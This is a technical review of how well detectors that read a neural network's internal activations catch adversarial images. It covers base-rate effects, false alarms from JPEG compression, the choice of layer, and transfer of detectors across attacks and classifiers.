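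Images altered this faintly rarely fool the classifier after being saved. When Rounds and colleagues rounded the pixel values of images from the standard DeepFool program to whole numbers, as saving does, only 2 of 993 still fooled it. They had to make the attack aim slightly past the class boundary, and then more than 90% still worked after rounding. The DeepFool column therefore describes images that an attacker could actually send.

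FGSM and CW made changes of similar average size to images on Xception, but at a 1% false-positive rate the detector caught twice as many FGSM images as CW images. The size of the changes therefore does not explain the gap in detection between the two attacks.

The ranking is also the reverse of that of Steinberg and Munro, who found CW the easiest attack to detect. Rounds and colleagues set CW's confidence parameter to 0.1 instead of 100, so their CW images stopped just past the class boundary. The experiments differ in many other ways, but this setting probably explains much of the contrast, and a detector's accuracy on CW means little unless the setting is reported too.

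### DeClaW

In *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*, Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a detector called DeClaW on 11 attacks against a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network. It correctly classified 96% of adversarial images and 93% of clean images, the highest figures from this period.

DeClaW computes 176 statistics from the 40,960 values that enter the network's last batch-normalisation layer, which rescales activations. Some count the values more than one standard deviation above or below the clean average. Others compare the image's histogram of values with that of clean images. A small neural network then classifies the image from these statistics. It can also identify the kind of attack with 93.5% accuracy when attacks that produce similar statistics share a label.

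The test may have been somewhat easy. The 102,000 adversarial images came from 10,000 photographs, each altered by up to 11 attacks, so versions of the same photograph may have been in both the training and test sets. Manohar-Alers and colleagues note that they still needed to test the method on more datasets and against attackers who know about it.

### What newer measurements add

These results are five or six years old, and recent studies have mostly measured related methods. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closest to Steinberg and Munro's setting, with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its method flags inputs that a model processes differently from a trusted set of examples. The AUC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), 0.888 for Square (which doesn't use gradients) and 0.880 for FGSM.

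AUC can be roughly converted to accuracy. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.880 would correspond to an accuracy of about 80%, and 0.982 to about 93%. By this estimate, the newer method is no better than the 2021 detector on FGSM but clearly better on iterative attacks, though the attacks used to test them may have differed in strength.

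In their 2026 work on vision-language models, Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a small neural network as the detector. They report strong results when the training and test attacks match, but the network's input is a summary of how well the image fits a fixed set of text prompts, not raw activations. Armenta used penultimate-layer activations in 2026, but fitted the detectors to clean images alone. All of them performed worse than a baseline that used a logistic regression, trained on each attack, to combine distance scores from several layers. The newest figures for a logistic regression on activations are in *Learning to Verify*, where Vashagh and Razavi-Far report results only for detector-aware attacks. It caught none of those adversarial images at a 5% false-positive rate.

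None of these measurements shows that a small detector on penultimate activations has become much more accurate on static attacks since 2021.

### When adversarial images are rare

All the accuracies above come from test sets with a large share of adversarial images. In most real systems that share would be tiny, so a larger fraction of the detector's alarms would be false.

Take DeClaW's figures and suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 images:

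| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 adversarial images | 96 | 4 |
| 99,900 clean images | 6,993 | 92,907 |

The detector raises 7,089 alarms, of which 96 are real. That is about 1.4%, or one in 74. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of incoming images that are adversarial, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. With d = 0.96 and f = 0.07, the answer depends heavily on π:

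| Share of images that are adversarial | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% |

The detector is still informative, because a flagged image is about 14 times as likely to be adversarial as the average image, and an image that passes has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being adversarial. But a team that checked alarms by hand would have to look at more than 7,000 images to find 96 attacks, and a system that rejected every flagged image would reject 7% of clean images. If the errors were independent, someone who submitted ten clean photographs would have about an even chance of having at least one rejected.

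The same arithmetic corrects a detector's score. If a score of 0.99 is an accurate probability when half the images are adversarial, the odds that the image is adversarial are 99 to 1. When only 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives a probability of about 9%.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If 1 in 1,000 images is adversarial, DeClaW would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 clean images, while still catching 96% of attacks, for half of its alarms to be real. This is hard to achieve. At a 1% false-positive rate, 8% of the ImageNet detector's alarms would be real if every attack were FGSM, and fewer than 2% if every attack were DeepFool.

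*NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector based on a record of the network's internal computation. It reports, among other measures, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, because low false-alarm rates matter in security. This measure is a better guide than accuracy, but when 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, a 1% false-positive rate still produces about ten false alarms for every adversarial image that arrives.

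False-positive rates much below 1% are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 clean images would produce only about ten false alarms, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen.

Misses also add up if an attacker can keep trying. If each adversarial image has a 4% chance of passing, independently of the others, an attacker who submits 17 different images has about a 50% chance of getting at least one through.

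A threshold chosen on the wrong mix of images can make a detector less accurate in use. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe their entry in a competition to tell real face images from fake ones. They tuned an extra rule on 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images. It caught 825 more fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more real images, a net gain on that set. But those figures are 16.5% of the fakes and 19.6% of the real images, so at the same rates the rule would lower accuracy on any set with equal numbers of each. In the competition, their system correctly labelled only 43% of one set of real images and 57% of another, which they blame on the way they chose this rule.

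### False alarms from compression and noise

The base-rate calculation assumes that clean images in use resemble the clean images in the test. The clean images in both Steinberg and Munro's test and DeClaW's were unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. Real systems receive many JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, especially at lower quality settings. Like an attack, it changes many pixel values slightly.

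After the competition, Kim and colleagues studied whether they could detect adversarial attacks on deepfake classifiers, which label a face real or fake. They had altered 1,002 generated faces by up to 2/255 per pixel value so that such classifiers would accept them as real. For each image, they measured the distance from its penultimate-layer activations to the nearer class average, real or fake, and scaled it by how much clean activations vary. They treated images with large distances as suspicious.

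When Kim and colleagues compared adversarial images with real faces compressed as JPEGs at quality 80, the harmless compressed face got the higher suspicion score in 82% of pairs on one classifier (AUC 0.182) and 93% on another (AUC 0.072). With stronger compression, those figures rose to about 98% and 99%. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the adversarial images would also flag nearly every compressed photograph.

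A likely reason is that the attack moves a fake's activations towards those of real faces, while compression has no such target. The lower AUC in each pair comes from a classifier that Kim and colleagues had not attacked directly, so some of the altered faces may have had little effect on it.

This test used a distance, not a trained detector. A trained detector can learn to ignore the marks of compression, provided that its clean training images include some. Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows what happens when they don't. They cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers changed, and trained a second model on the 24 changes. It reached an AUC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unaltered generated faces. On the competition's test images, its false-positive rate depended on the JPEG quality, which they had to estimate from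 the images:

| Estimated JPEG quality | Number of images | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 60 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 70 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 80 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 90 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Across all six groups, the rate is about 27%, more than 50 times the rate in the first test. This detector reads outputs instead of activations, so the exact figures may not apply to a detector trained on activations, but such a detector runs the same risk if its clean class contains no compressed images.

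Noise resembled adversarial changes less than compression did. Kim and colleagues disturbed 20 real images and compared the resulting changes in the classifier's output with those for adversarial images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. JPEG compression scored between 0.92 and 0.96, and blurring between 0.67 and 0.77. Faint random noise scored 0.89, but noise two and a half times as strong scored 0.68. Faint noise may therefore be more likely than strong noise to be mistaken for an attack, but the test used only 20 images and, like the previous test, measured outputs rather than hidden activations.

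Adding compressed images to the training data worked well in a small trial. Kim and colleagues measured distances at five layers of a network and trained a logistic regression to combine them, using 100 images each of real faces, unaltered fakes, compressed real faces and adversarial images. The regression perfectly separated the adversarial images from the other three groups, even though the distances at two of the five layers, used alone, made most compressed faces look more suspicious than adversarial ones.

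The same detector flagged none of the competition's 24,404 images and missed all 1,002 of Kim and colleagues' own adversarial images. They had recalculated what counted as a normal activation from the larger and more varied collection, which made the average distance almost seven times as large, but the logistic regression was still fitted to distances on the old scale. After each of five attempted repairs, the detector caught at most 4.4% of their adversarial images. A detector trained directly on activations has no such reference to recalculate, but its threshold also depends on a particular set of clean images, so its false-positive rate can change when the incoming images differ from them.

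## Which layer should the detector read?

No single layer is best for every attack. The penultimate layer takes the least compute to read and often works well, but a middle layer has worked better on several common attacks. Scoring several layers separately and combining the scores can do slightly better than the penultimate layer alone. Joining all the activations into one long vector can do far worse.

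### What changes from layer to layer

The early layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, grids that record how strongly a pattern, such as an edge, appears at each position in the image. In the usual 18-layer design for CIFAR-10, the first layer outputs 64 maps of 32 by 32 positions, or 65,536 numbers per image. The last convolutional layer outputs 512 maps of 4 by 4 positions. The network then averages each map into one number, which gives the 512 penultimate activations.

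Averaging each feature map before the penultimate layer keeps how strongly a pattern appears but discards where it appears. If an attack raises the values in the left half of a map by 1 and lowers those in the right half by 1, the average doesn't change, so a detector on the penultimate layer can't detect the attack. A detector on the maps could, but a fully connected hidden layer of 100 units would need more than 6.5 million weights for the maps' 65,536 inputs, compared with 51,200 for the penultimate layer. A small convolutional network avoids most of this growth by applying the same weights at every position.

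Early layers are also more sensitive to harmless disturbances. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies networks split between two machines, with the detector at the split. On MobileNet, stronger noise noticeably weakened detection at layer 20 but had little effect at a deeper layer.

According to *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), the features of an adversarial image gradually change with depth from those of its correct class to those of the wrong one. The paper's method therefore relabels suspicious images by a vote among middle layers and ignores the last few. A detector on an early layer has to find a faint disturbance in activations that otherwise fit the image, while one on a late layer has to find something odd in activations that already resemble the wrong class.

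Researchers have found signs of adversarial images in both early and deep layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* reports that adversarial images shift the distribution of activations in early layers, and that retraining only those layers is enough to make a network robust. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* found the clearest separation between adversarial and normal images in the deepest layers. The two findings are compatible, because a disturbance can begin early and still be easiest to measure after later layers have amplified it.

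### One detector at different depths

Metzen and colleagues compared small convolutional detectors attached at different depths of a 32-layer ResNet, a network whose blocks add their output to their input. The ResNet classified 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They trained each detector on one attack at a time and, for this comparison, gave each attack the smallest budget that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

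A middle layer worked best for FGSM and the iterative attacks. By that layer, the network has computed fairly abstract features, but its feature maps still have their full spatial resolution. A later layer worked best for DeepFool.

With the detector at these positions, its accuracy on a balanced set was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. The most damaging attacks were easier to detect because a larger budget fools the classifier more often but also leaves more for the detector to find. These results apply to a defender who knows which attack to expect, since both the training images and the detector's position depend on the attack. A real defender would have to choose one position in advance or run more than one detector.

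*Unity is strength* (2021) found a similar split with other ways of scoring a ResNet's layers. The last layer was most useful against DeepFool, while the second and fourth layers were mostly best against other attacks. This may be because DeepFool's changes are so small that they become visible only after the network has amplified them. That can't be the whole explanation, because CW also makes small changes, yet it was easiest to detect in the second layer on CIFAR-10.

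Metzen and colleagues also tested larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using VGG16, an older convolutional network, as the classifier. Based on preliminary experiments, they attached the detector after the fourth of VGG16's five pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps. The detector had five convolutional layers of 196 maps each, or about 2.3 million weights.

The detector was at least 85% accurate on every attack setting except the iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400 on the 0–255 scale, where it did no better than guessing. That budget allows a change of about one step per value when spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image.

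Even such a faint attack leaves traces at that layer. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the fainter version with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues suggest that training on the faint images failed to find these traces because it had become stuck in a poor solution. A chance-level result is therefore weak evidence against a layer, at least until someone has tried training the detector on a stronger version of the attack.

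### Joining activations and combining scores

Using all the layers together can work badly, even if different layers reveal different attacks, as Armenta reported in September 2026. Armenta tested six standard detectors on AlexNet with CIFAR-10 and 16 attacks, fitting each detector only to clean images. The detectors measure how unusual an image's activations are, in different ways. The table gives the average AUC with the penultimate activations and with the activations of all hidden layers joined into one vector.

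| Detector | What it measures | Penultimate layer | All layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the nearest class average, adjusted for normal variation | 0.917 | 0.208 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest clean images | 0.904 | 0.165 |
| Kernel density | How densely clean images surround the image | 0.909 | 0.289 |
| Gaussian mixture | Fit to a set of bell-shaped clusters | 0.847 | 0.176 |
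| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the clean images | 0.512 | 0.356 |
| Isolation forest | How few random cuts separate the image from the rest | 0.853 | 0.175 |

All six detectors had an AUC below 0.5 on the joined vector. The detector with an AUC of 0.208 gave the clean image a higher suspicion score than the adversarial one in about 79% of pairs, so its scores did separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

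Reversing the scores would turn 0.208 into 0.792. The best reversed detector, k-nearest neighbours, would reach 0.835, still below its 0.904 on the penultimate layer. A defender with only clean images also could not know that the scores needed reversing.

Part of the problem is probably that variation in large early layers hides changes in small late ones. Suppose all activations are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. For 512 penultimate activations, the squared distance of a clean image from the average is about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An attack that adds 100 to this distance shifts it by about three standard deviations, for an AUC of about 0.99. If the vector also includes 65,536 early activations that the attack hardly affects, the squared distance is about 66,048, with a standard deviation of 363. Adding 100 now shifts the distance by less than a third of a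 standard deviation, and the AUC falls to about 0.58.

When some layers dominate the score and hide the signal from the others, the AUC can fall towards 0.5 but not below it. An AUC below 0.5 requires adversarial images to look more ordinary than clean ones in the dominant layers. This could happen if attacks made the activations smaller overall, since small activations can lie closer to the average than large ones. Li and Li found unusually low logits in adversarial images, but nobody has shown that this explains the AlexNet result. The cause is hard to check because Armenta no longer has the individual scores behind the table.

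Joining layers can still work. *MM++* (2026) joins selected layers to detect out-of-distribution images, which are images unlike those the classifier was trained on. It first rescales each layer's activations to the same total length so that no layer dominates because of its size. It then estimates how the activations vary together, both within and across layers, using a correction that keeps the estimate stable when there are many activations and few images. An unusual combination of early and late activations can therefore raise the score even if each layer looks normal by itself. Rounds and colleagues' probe, described earlier, instead limits the imbalance by condensing each layer to a few numbers before joining them.

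A simpler solution is to score each layer separately and combine the scores:

s = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_L M_L + b

Here M₁ to M_L are the Mahalanobis scores of the L layers, and a logistic regression learns the weights w₁ to w_L and the offset b. Each layer contributes one number, regardless of how many activations it has. Weights can be negative, so a layer that ranks images backwards is still useful. Lee and colleagues designed a detector of this kind in 2018, and it reached an average AUC of 0.937 in Armenta's comparison.

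Combining several layers with a logistic regression scores only 0.02 above the penultimate layer's 0.917, and some of that gain may come from the adversarial images used to train the regression rather than from the extra layers. Reducing the penultimate activations to their 16 strongest directions achieved part of the gain without extra layers or adversarial training images, raising the Mahalanobis detector's score to 0.925.

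Other studies mostly support using several layers. In *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), reading more than one of the last layers helped against every attack tested on CIFAR-10 but only some on MNIST (handwritten digits). *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) combines two kinds of score from individual layers with one score from the output. With classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the combination was the best method or within 1% of the best in all eight cases. The same study shows that relying on one fixed layer is risky, because on a 34-layer ResNet the Mahalanobis scores of layers 2, 3 and 5 helped to detect images from three outside datasets but were unlikely to help with a fourth.

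Separate detectors at different depths can work better than a weighted sum of layer scores. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) got better results this way on medical images, where it found that different abnormalities are easiest to detect at different depths. In a weighted sum, ordinary scores from other layers can hide a strong signal from one layer. But each separate detector adds its own false alarms, so the defender must set stricter thresholds to keep the total rate down.

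### Reading all the dense layers

In *DLA* (Dense-Layer-Analysis), Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) extended the method for penultimate-layer detectors to all of a network's dense layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They call their detector the "alarm model".

The idea came from software testing. Testers measure a neural network's "neuron coverage", roughly the share of units that a set of inputs activates, to find out how thoroughly they have tested it. Sperl and colleagues argue that adversarial images produce a distinctive pattern of coverage, and they report successful detection for image, text and audio classifiers. Sperl's doctoral thesis, *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023), includes this work and a test of whether the alarm model could pick out adversarial images when the clean set included noisy ones.

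How much a detector gains from reading all the hidden dense layers, rather than only the penultimate layer, depends on the classifier. VGG16 has two hidden dense layers of 4,096 units each, so the alarm model would read 8,192 activations instead of 4,096. A ResNet's only dense layer produces the logits, and its penultimate activations come from averaging feature maps. The layers in this design are also near the end of the network, so the alarm model can't use the spatial detail that helped Metzen and colleagues detect FGSM images.

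### Predicting late activations from early ones

Layer Regression makes direct use of the contrast between early and late layers. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, reason that an attack changes early activations only slightly but late ones a great deal. A model that has learned to predict late activations from early ones on clean images should therefore make larger errors on adversarial images. The method has four steps:

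1. Take a slice of the activations from each of three early or middle layers and join the slices into one vector.
2. Train a small network with two hidden layers to predict the penultimate activations from this vector, using clean images only.
3. For a new image, compute the mean squared error between the predicted and actual penultimate activations.
4. Flag the image if the error exceeds a threshold taken from the errors on clean images.

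Mumcu and Yilmaz present a proof that an attack always changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's, but this can't hold for every network. In a network with the usual activation functions, multiplying the first layer's activations by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 makes the change in the first layer 100 times larger without affecting the network's output. The argument is better read as a reason to expect the pattern in ordinary networks. Mumcu and Yilmaz observed it on ResNet-50 under PGD, measuring each change relative to the size of the activations.

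Across six classifiers and seven attacks, the detector's average AUC was 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.893 and 0.765 for the best of seven other methods. The test included only adversarial images that fooled the classifier and clean images that it labelled correctly. The paper reports AUC throughout and gives no detection rates at a low false-positive rate.

The detector's performance depends heavily on which layers it reads. The table shows its AUC for DeiT, a transformer image classifier, on CIFAR-100. PIF is an attack that alters the image patch by patch.

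| Attention layers used as input | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last only | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The best input for the detector comes from between the first layer and the last attention layer, and the exact position depends on the dataset. By the last attention layer, the attack has already changed the activations, so the prediction changes along with the target and the error stays small. The attack has barely changed the first layer's activations, but predicting the penultimate activations from so far away is hard, and the error is large even for clean images. On ImageNet, Mumcu and Yilmaz used the 8th, 13th and 17th layers of DeiT and reached 0.997 for PGD and 0.999 for PIF.

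The main CIFAR-100 results for DeiT under PGD and PIF are the same 0.867 and 0.972 as in the layer comparison, so Mumcu and Yilmaz chose the layers using attacks that they then used to report performance. This weakens the test. It also means that they used adversarial images to choose the detector's layers, although training it requires none.

### Adding small networks at many layers

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, describe U-CAN, which reshapes the activations of each layer before a detector uses them. They freeze the classifier and attach a small auxiliary block to each of 12 to 16 layers. Each block reduces the number of feature maps, averages over positions and rescales the result to length 1.

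The blocks train on clean images with their class labels. The loss comes from face recognition and uses cos(θ + m) instead of cos θ for the correct class, where θ is the angle between an image's vector and the centre of its class, and m is a fixed margin. This makes the task harder than ordinary classification, so each block learns to pack the images of a class tightly together and leave gaps between classes. An adversarial image that is moving from one class to another should be easier to detect.

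U-CAN needs an existing detector to make the final decision. It worked best with Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which trains a separate classifier on each of several layers and rejects images when their outputs are inconsistent. To decide which layers to use, Mizrahi and colleagues measured how well each one separated the classes on clean images. They dropped the earliest layers and kept the rest, starting between the 3rd and the 8th depending on the classifier and dataset.

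The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. Over 54 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack setting, U-CAN with DNR averaged an F1 of 90.13%, and DNR alone averaged 78.28%. The best competing method, which uses an autoencoder trained on clean images, averaged 88.91%.

F1 has a different baseline from accuracy. On a balanced set, a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 66.7%, because it catches all the attacks and half its flags are correct. On the vision transformer, DNR alone scored between 66.4% and 69.0%, about the same as that baseline. Adding U-CAN raised all of these scores to at least 92.6%.

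The average includes losses on three of the nine pairs of classifier and dataset, where DNR alone already scored between 97.3% and 99.4%. Adding U-CAN lowered the score in all 18 tests on those pairs, in one case from 98.6% to 80.0%. U-CAN therefore made DNR more consistent across classifiers but did not improve it on every one.

For each combination, Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. This requires adversarial images from the attack being tested, which a defender relying on clean images wouldn't have. All the methods would probably score lower with a threshold fixed in advance.

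### What the extra layers cost

A penultimate detector is very cheap by comparison.

| Detector | Activations it uses | Training images | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinberg and Munro's, on one network | Penultimate layer | Clean and adversarial | 51,401 |
| Metzen and colleagues' on VGG16 | One middle layer | Clean and adversarial | About 2.3 million |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | All dense layers | Clean and adversarial | Depends on the alarm model |
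| Layer Regression | Parts of three layers, plus the penultimate layer | Clean | Depends on the hidden layers |
| U-CAN | Most layers | Clean, with class labels | 0.65 to 8.1 million, plus the partner detector |

For Layer Regression on VGG19, the three slices contain 9,375 numbers. A first hidden layer of only 100 units would need 937,500 weights, about 18 times the size of Steinberg and Munro's whole detector. Layer Regression is still fast. Mumcu and Yilmaz measured 0.0004 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card, compared with 0.0026 to 0.26 seconds for the seven other methods.

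U-CAN's blocks make up about 1% of the full model on VGG-16 and the vision transformer, but about 25% on ResNet-50. Training them took up to 1,500 passes through the data. Once trained, they make DNR faster because the vectors they produce are shorter than the original activations. Mizrahi and colleagues report that DNR took an average of 0.836 seconds per batch of eight images with U-CAN and 0.804 without it, measured on a single processor thread. The 0.804 figure is a mistake, because the nine times they list for DNR alone average 2.01 seconds. DNR was faster with U-CAN in every case.

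The accuracy gained by reading additional layers is harder to determine. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared Layer Regression mainly with methods that alter the image and check whether the label changes, and Mizrahi and colleagues compared U-CAN only with detectors trained without adversarial images. Neither comparison included a small detector trained on penultimate-layer activations and tested on the same attacks.

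## Does a trained detector still work on new attacks and new classifiers?

A trained detector usually works on new attacks that resemble the ones it was trained on, but it can do much worse on others. It generally fails on a new classifier unless someone retrains or adapts it, because the activations it reads no longer mean the same thing.

### Why a detector may learn one attack's traces

Training optimises a detector only to separate the clean images in the training set from the adversarial ones. If all of those adversarial images come from FGSM, which moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, the detector can reach a low loss by recognising the effect of that uniform step, without learning a more general rule. CW makes no such step, so this detector could miss CW images entirely. Steinberg and Munro saw a failure of this kind in the other direction, when a detector that was 87% accurate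 on CW images was only 60% accurate on FGSM images.

*SafetyNet* points out that a defender generally can't know during training which attacks will come later. The defender can collect clean images, but not examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is the argument for treating detection as an "open-set" problem, one in which classes absent from training can appear in use. In this approach, a model learns what clean images look like and flags images that differ from them.

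Rojas (2025) takes this approach in a master's thesis, arguing that most detectors either fail against attackers with full access or don't generalise across attack types. The thesis adapts "uninformed students", a method for finding defects in manufactured goods. Student networks learn to reproduce a teacher network's features on normal images, and the method flags an image as abnormal if the students' features differ greatly from the teacher's. The teacher is a pretrained ResNet-18.

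The open-set approach does not use what the defender knows about existing attacks, and it can flag clean images that are unusual, such as heavily compressed photographs. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how well detectors trained on known attacks work on new ones.

### From faint alterations to strong ones

Metzen and colleagues trained detectors on an attack with one perturbation budget and tested them on the same attack with other budgets. On both CIFAR-10 and ten-class ImageNet, detectors trained on small perturbations worked well on large ones, but detectors trained on large perturbations generally did poorly on small ones.

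An invented example shows one reason. Suppose a combination of activations has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. A faint attack raises its value by 1, and a strong attack by 4. The most accurate detector puts its threshold halfway between the clean and adversarial averages.

| Detector trained on | Threshold | Accuracy on the faint attack | Accuracy on the strong attack |
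|---|---|---|---|
| Faint attack | 0.5 | 69% | 85% |
| Strong attack | 2 | 57% | 98% |

The detector trained on the strong attack catches only 16% of the faint images because most of them score below its threshold. But the two detectors rank images identically, and both have an AUC of 0.76 on the faint attack, so they would catch equally many if a defender set their thresholds from clean images. Real detectors may also learn different traces from faint and strong images, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix that. Metzen and colleagues report accuracy, so their results don't separate the two causes.

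The ImageNet detector mentioned earlier is an exception, because it was trained on a strong version of the iterative L2 attack and still detected a weak one.

### From one attack to another

Metzen and colleagues also tested each ImageNet detector on attacks it was not trained on. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set, with results in bold where the training and test attacks are the same.

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
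|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | **89%** | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative L∞ | 88% | **87%** | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative L2 | 63% | 61% | **90%** | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | **85%** | 83% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | **91%** |

Detectors transfer well between FGSM and the iterative L∞ attack, which repeats the FGSM step. They transfer less well between the two iterative attacks (74% and 61%), which use different norms. Sharing a norm therefore matters more for transfer here than sharing an iterative procedure.

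How well a detector transfers between two attacks also depends on which one it was trained on. A detector trained on FGSM is 61% accurate on DeepFool L2, but one trained on DeepFool L2 is 84% accurate on FGSM. The detector trained on DeepFool L∞ is at least 81% accurate on every attack. On the iterative L∞ attack it is 89% accurate, compared with 87% for the detector trained on that attack, though with only 500 test photographs the two-point gap could be chance.

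Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones, but on CIFAR-10 DeepFool was an exception to the pattern of stronger to weaker. Detectors trained on the iterative attacks did well on the weaker FGSM, and detectors trained on FGSM failed on the iterative attacks, as expected. But detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack, did poorly on the others, while detectors trained on the iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool.

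The choice of layer may explain the contrast. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the DeepFool detectors read a later layer than the others, while all the ImageNet detectors read the same layer. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018), whose detector uses information about which pixels most affect the classifier's output, also found that detectors trained on strong attacks work on weak ones. Steinberg and Munro's CW detector is a counterexample, since CW fooled their classifier far more often than FGSM did.

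Metzen and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on whether different attacks choose similar alterations, and so leave similar traces.

*SafetyNet* trained its own detector and Metzen and colleagues' design on an L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, then tested both on other attacks. The unseen attacks easily got past Metzen and colleagues' detector, while SafetyNet's lost less accuracy. SafetyNet's detector compares an image's coarse activation code with stored examples. *SafetyNet* attributes the better transfer to the coarse code, which removes subtle details unrelated to tampering.

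### Close relatives and unfamiliar attacks

A test on unseen attacks can be easy if they are similar to the training attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on the rest. Seven of the eight belong to the same family as FGSM. A detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks.

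The eighth attack, TIPIM, was harder to detect. The paper describes its alterations as physical rather than digital. The macro-F1, the average F1 score for the clean and adversarial classes, was 84.39% for the detector trained on FGSM and 89.02% for the one trained on BIM.

The same pattern appears in the work of Vashagh and Razavi-Far on CLIP-style models. They trained one detector per attack, and then tested the detector trained on PGD against four other attacks. These are the average AUCs over three datasets and three image encoders:

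| Test attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM (iterative FGSM with momentum) | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

AutoAttack relies heavily on refined versions of PGD, and the PGD detector performs only slightly worse on it. Flow warps the image slightly instead of adding to pixel values, and the detector's performance drops more than four times as much. Flow is the easiest of the four attacks to detect when a detector is trained on it, so the PGD detector transfers poorly because of its training data, not because Flow leaves too few traces in the activations.

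### Training on several attacks at once

Training a detector on a mixture of attacks prevents it from reaching a low loss by learning only a trace specific to FGSM. But it can still reach a low loss by learning a separate trace for each attack in the mixture, which wouldn't help it detect an attack that leaves a different trace.

Testing a detector on the same attacks it was trained on can't show whether it learned a general rule or only those particular attacks. For this reason, *NeuroTrace*, which trains one detector on several attacks and tests it on each of them, calls the result "multi-attack robustness" instead of "attack-agnostic" detection. For a stricter test, it trains only on white-box attacks, which use the classifier's internals, and tests on black-box attacks, which don't. It then does the reverse.

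*FeatureLens* (2025), whose detector uses features of the image instead of hidden activations, also excludes the training attack from its transfer tests. It uses FGSM, PGD, CW, a mixed test set, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained its detector on FGSM and PGD together and tested it on CW and three other unseen attacks. Accuracy was between 93.5% and 97.5%. On CW, the detector caught every adversarial image, and 95% of its flags were correct. FGSM and PGD are very similar, so a varied training set can hardly explain this result. The design of the detector probably matters more.

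The mixture is useful in practice because one detector can cover several known attacks. Metzen and colleagues considered this essential for safety-related systems but left it to later work.

### Why activations from two networks do not line up

A new classifier is harder for an activation detector to handle than a new attack. Suppose a company replaces its 18-layer classifier with another of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Both have 512 penultimate activations, so the old detector can still run on the new classifier. But the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 40 might respond to fur in the old network and to wheels in the new one.

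Reordering the units would not fully solve the problem. Two networks can also divide the same information differently, so that a single unit in one corresponds to a mixture of many units in the other. Their activations can differ in scale, which invalidates the detector's threshold. A network with a different design may also have a different number of activations. For example, MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, has 1,280 in its penultimate layer.

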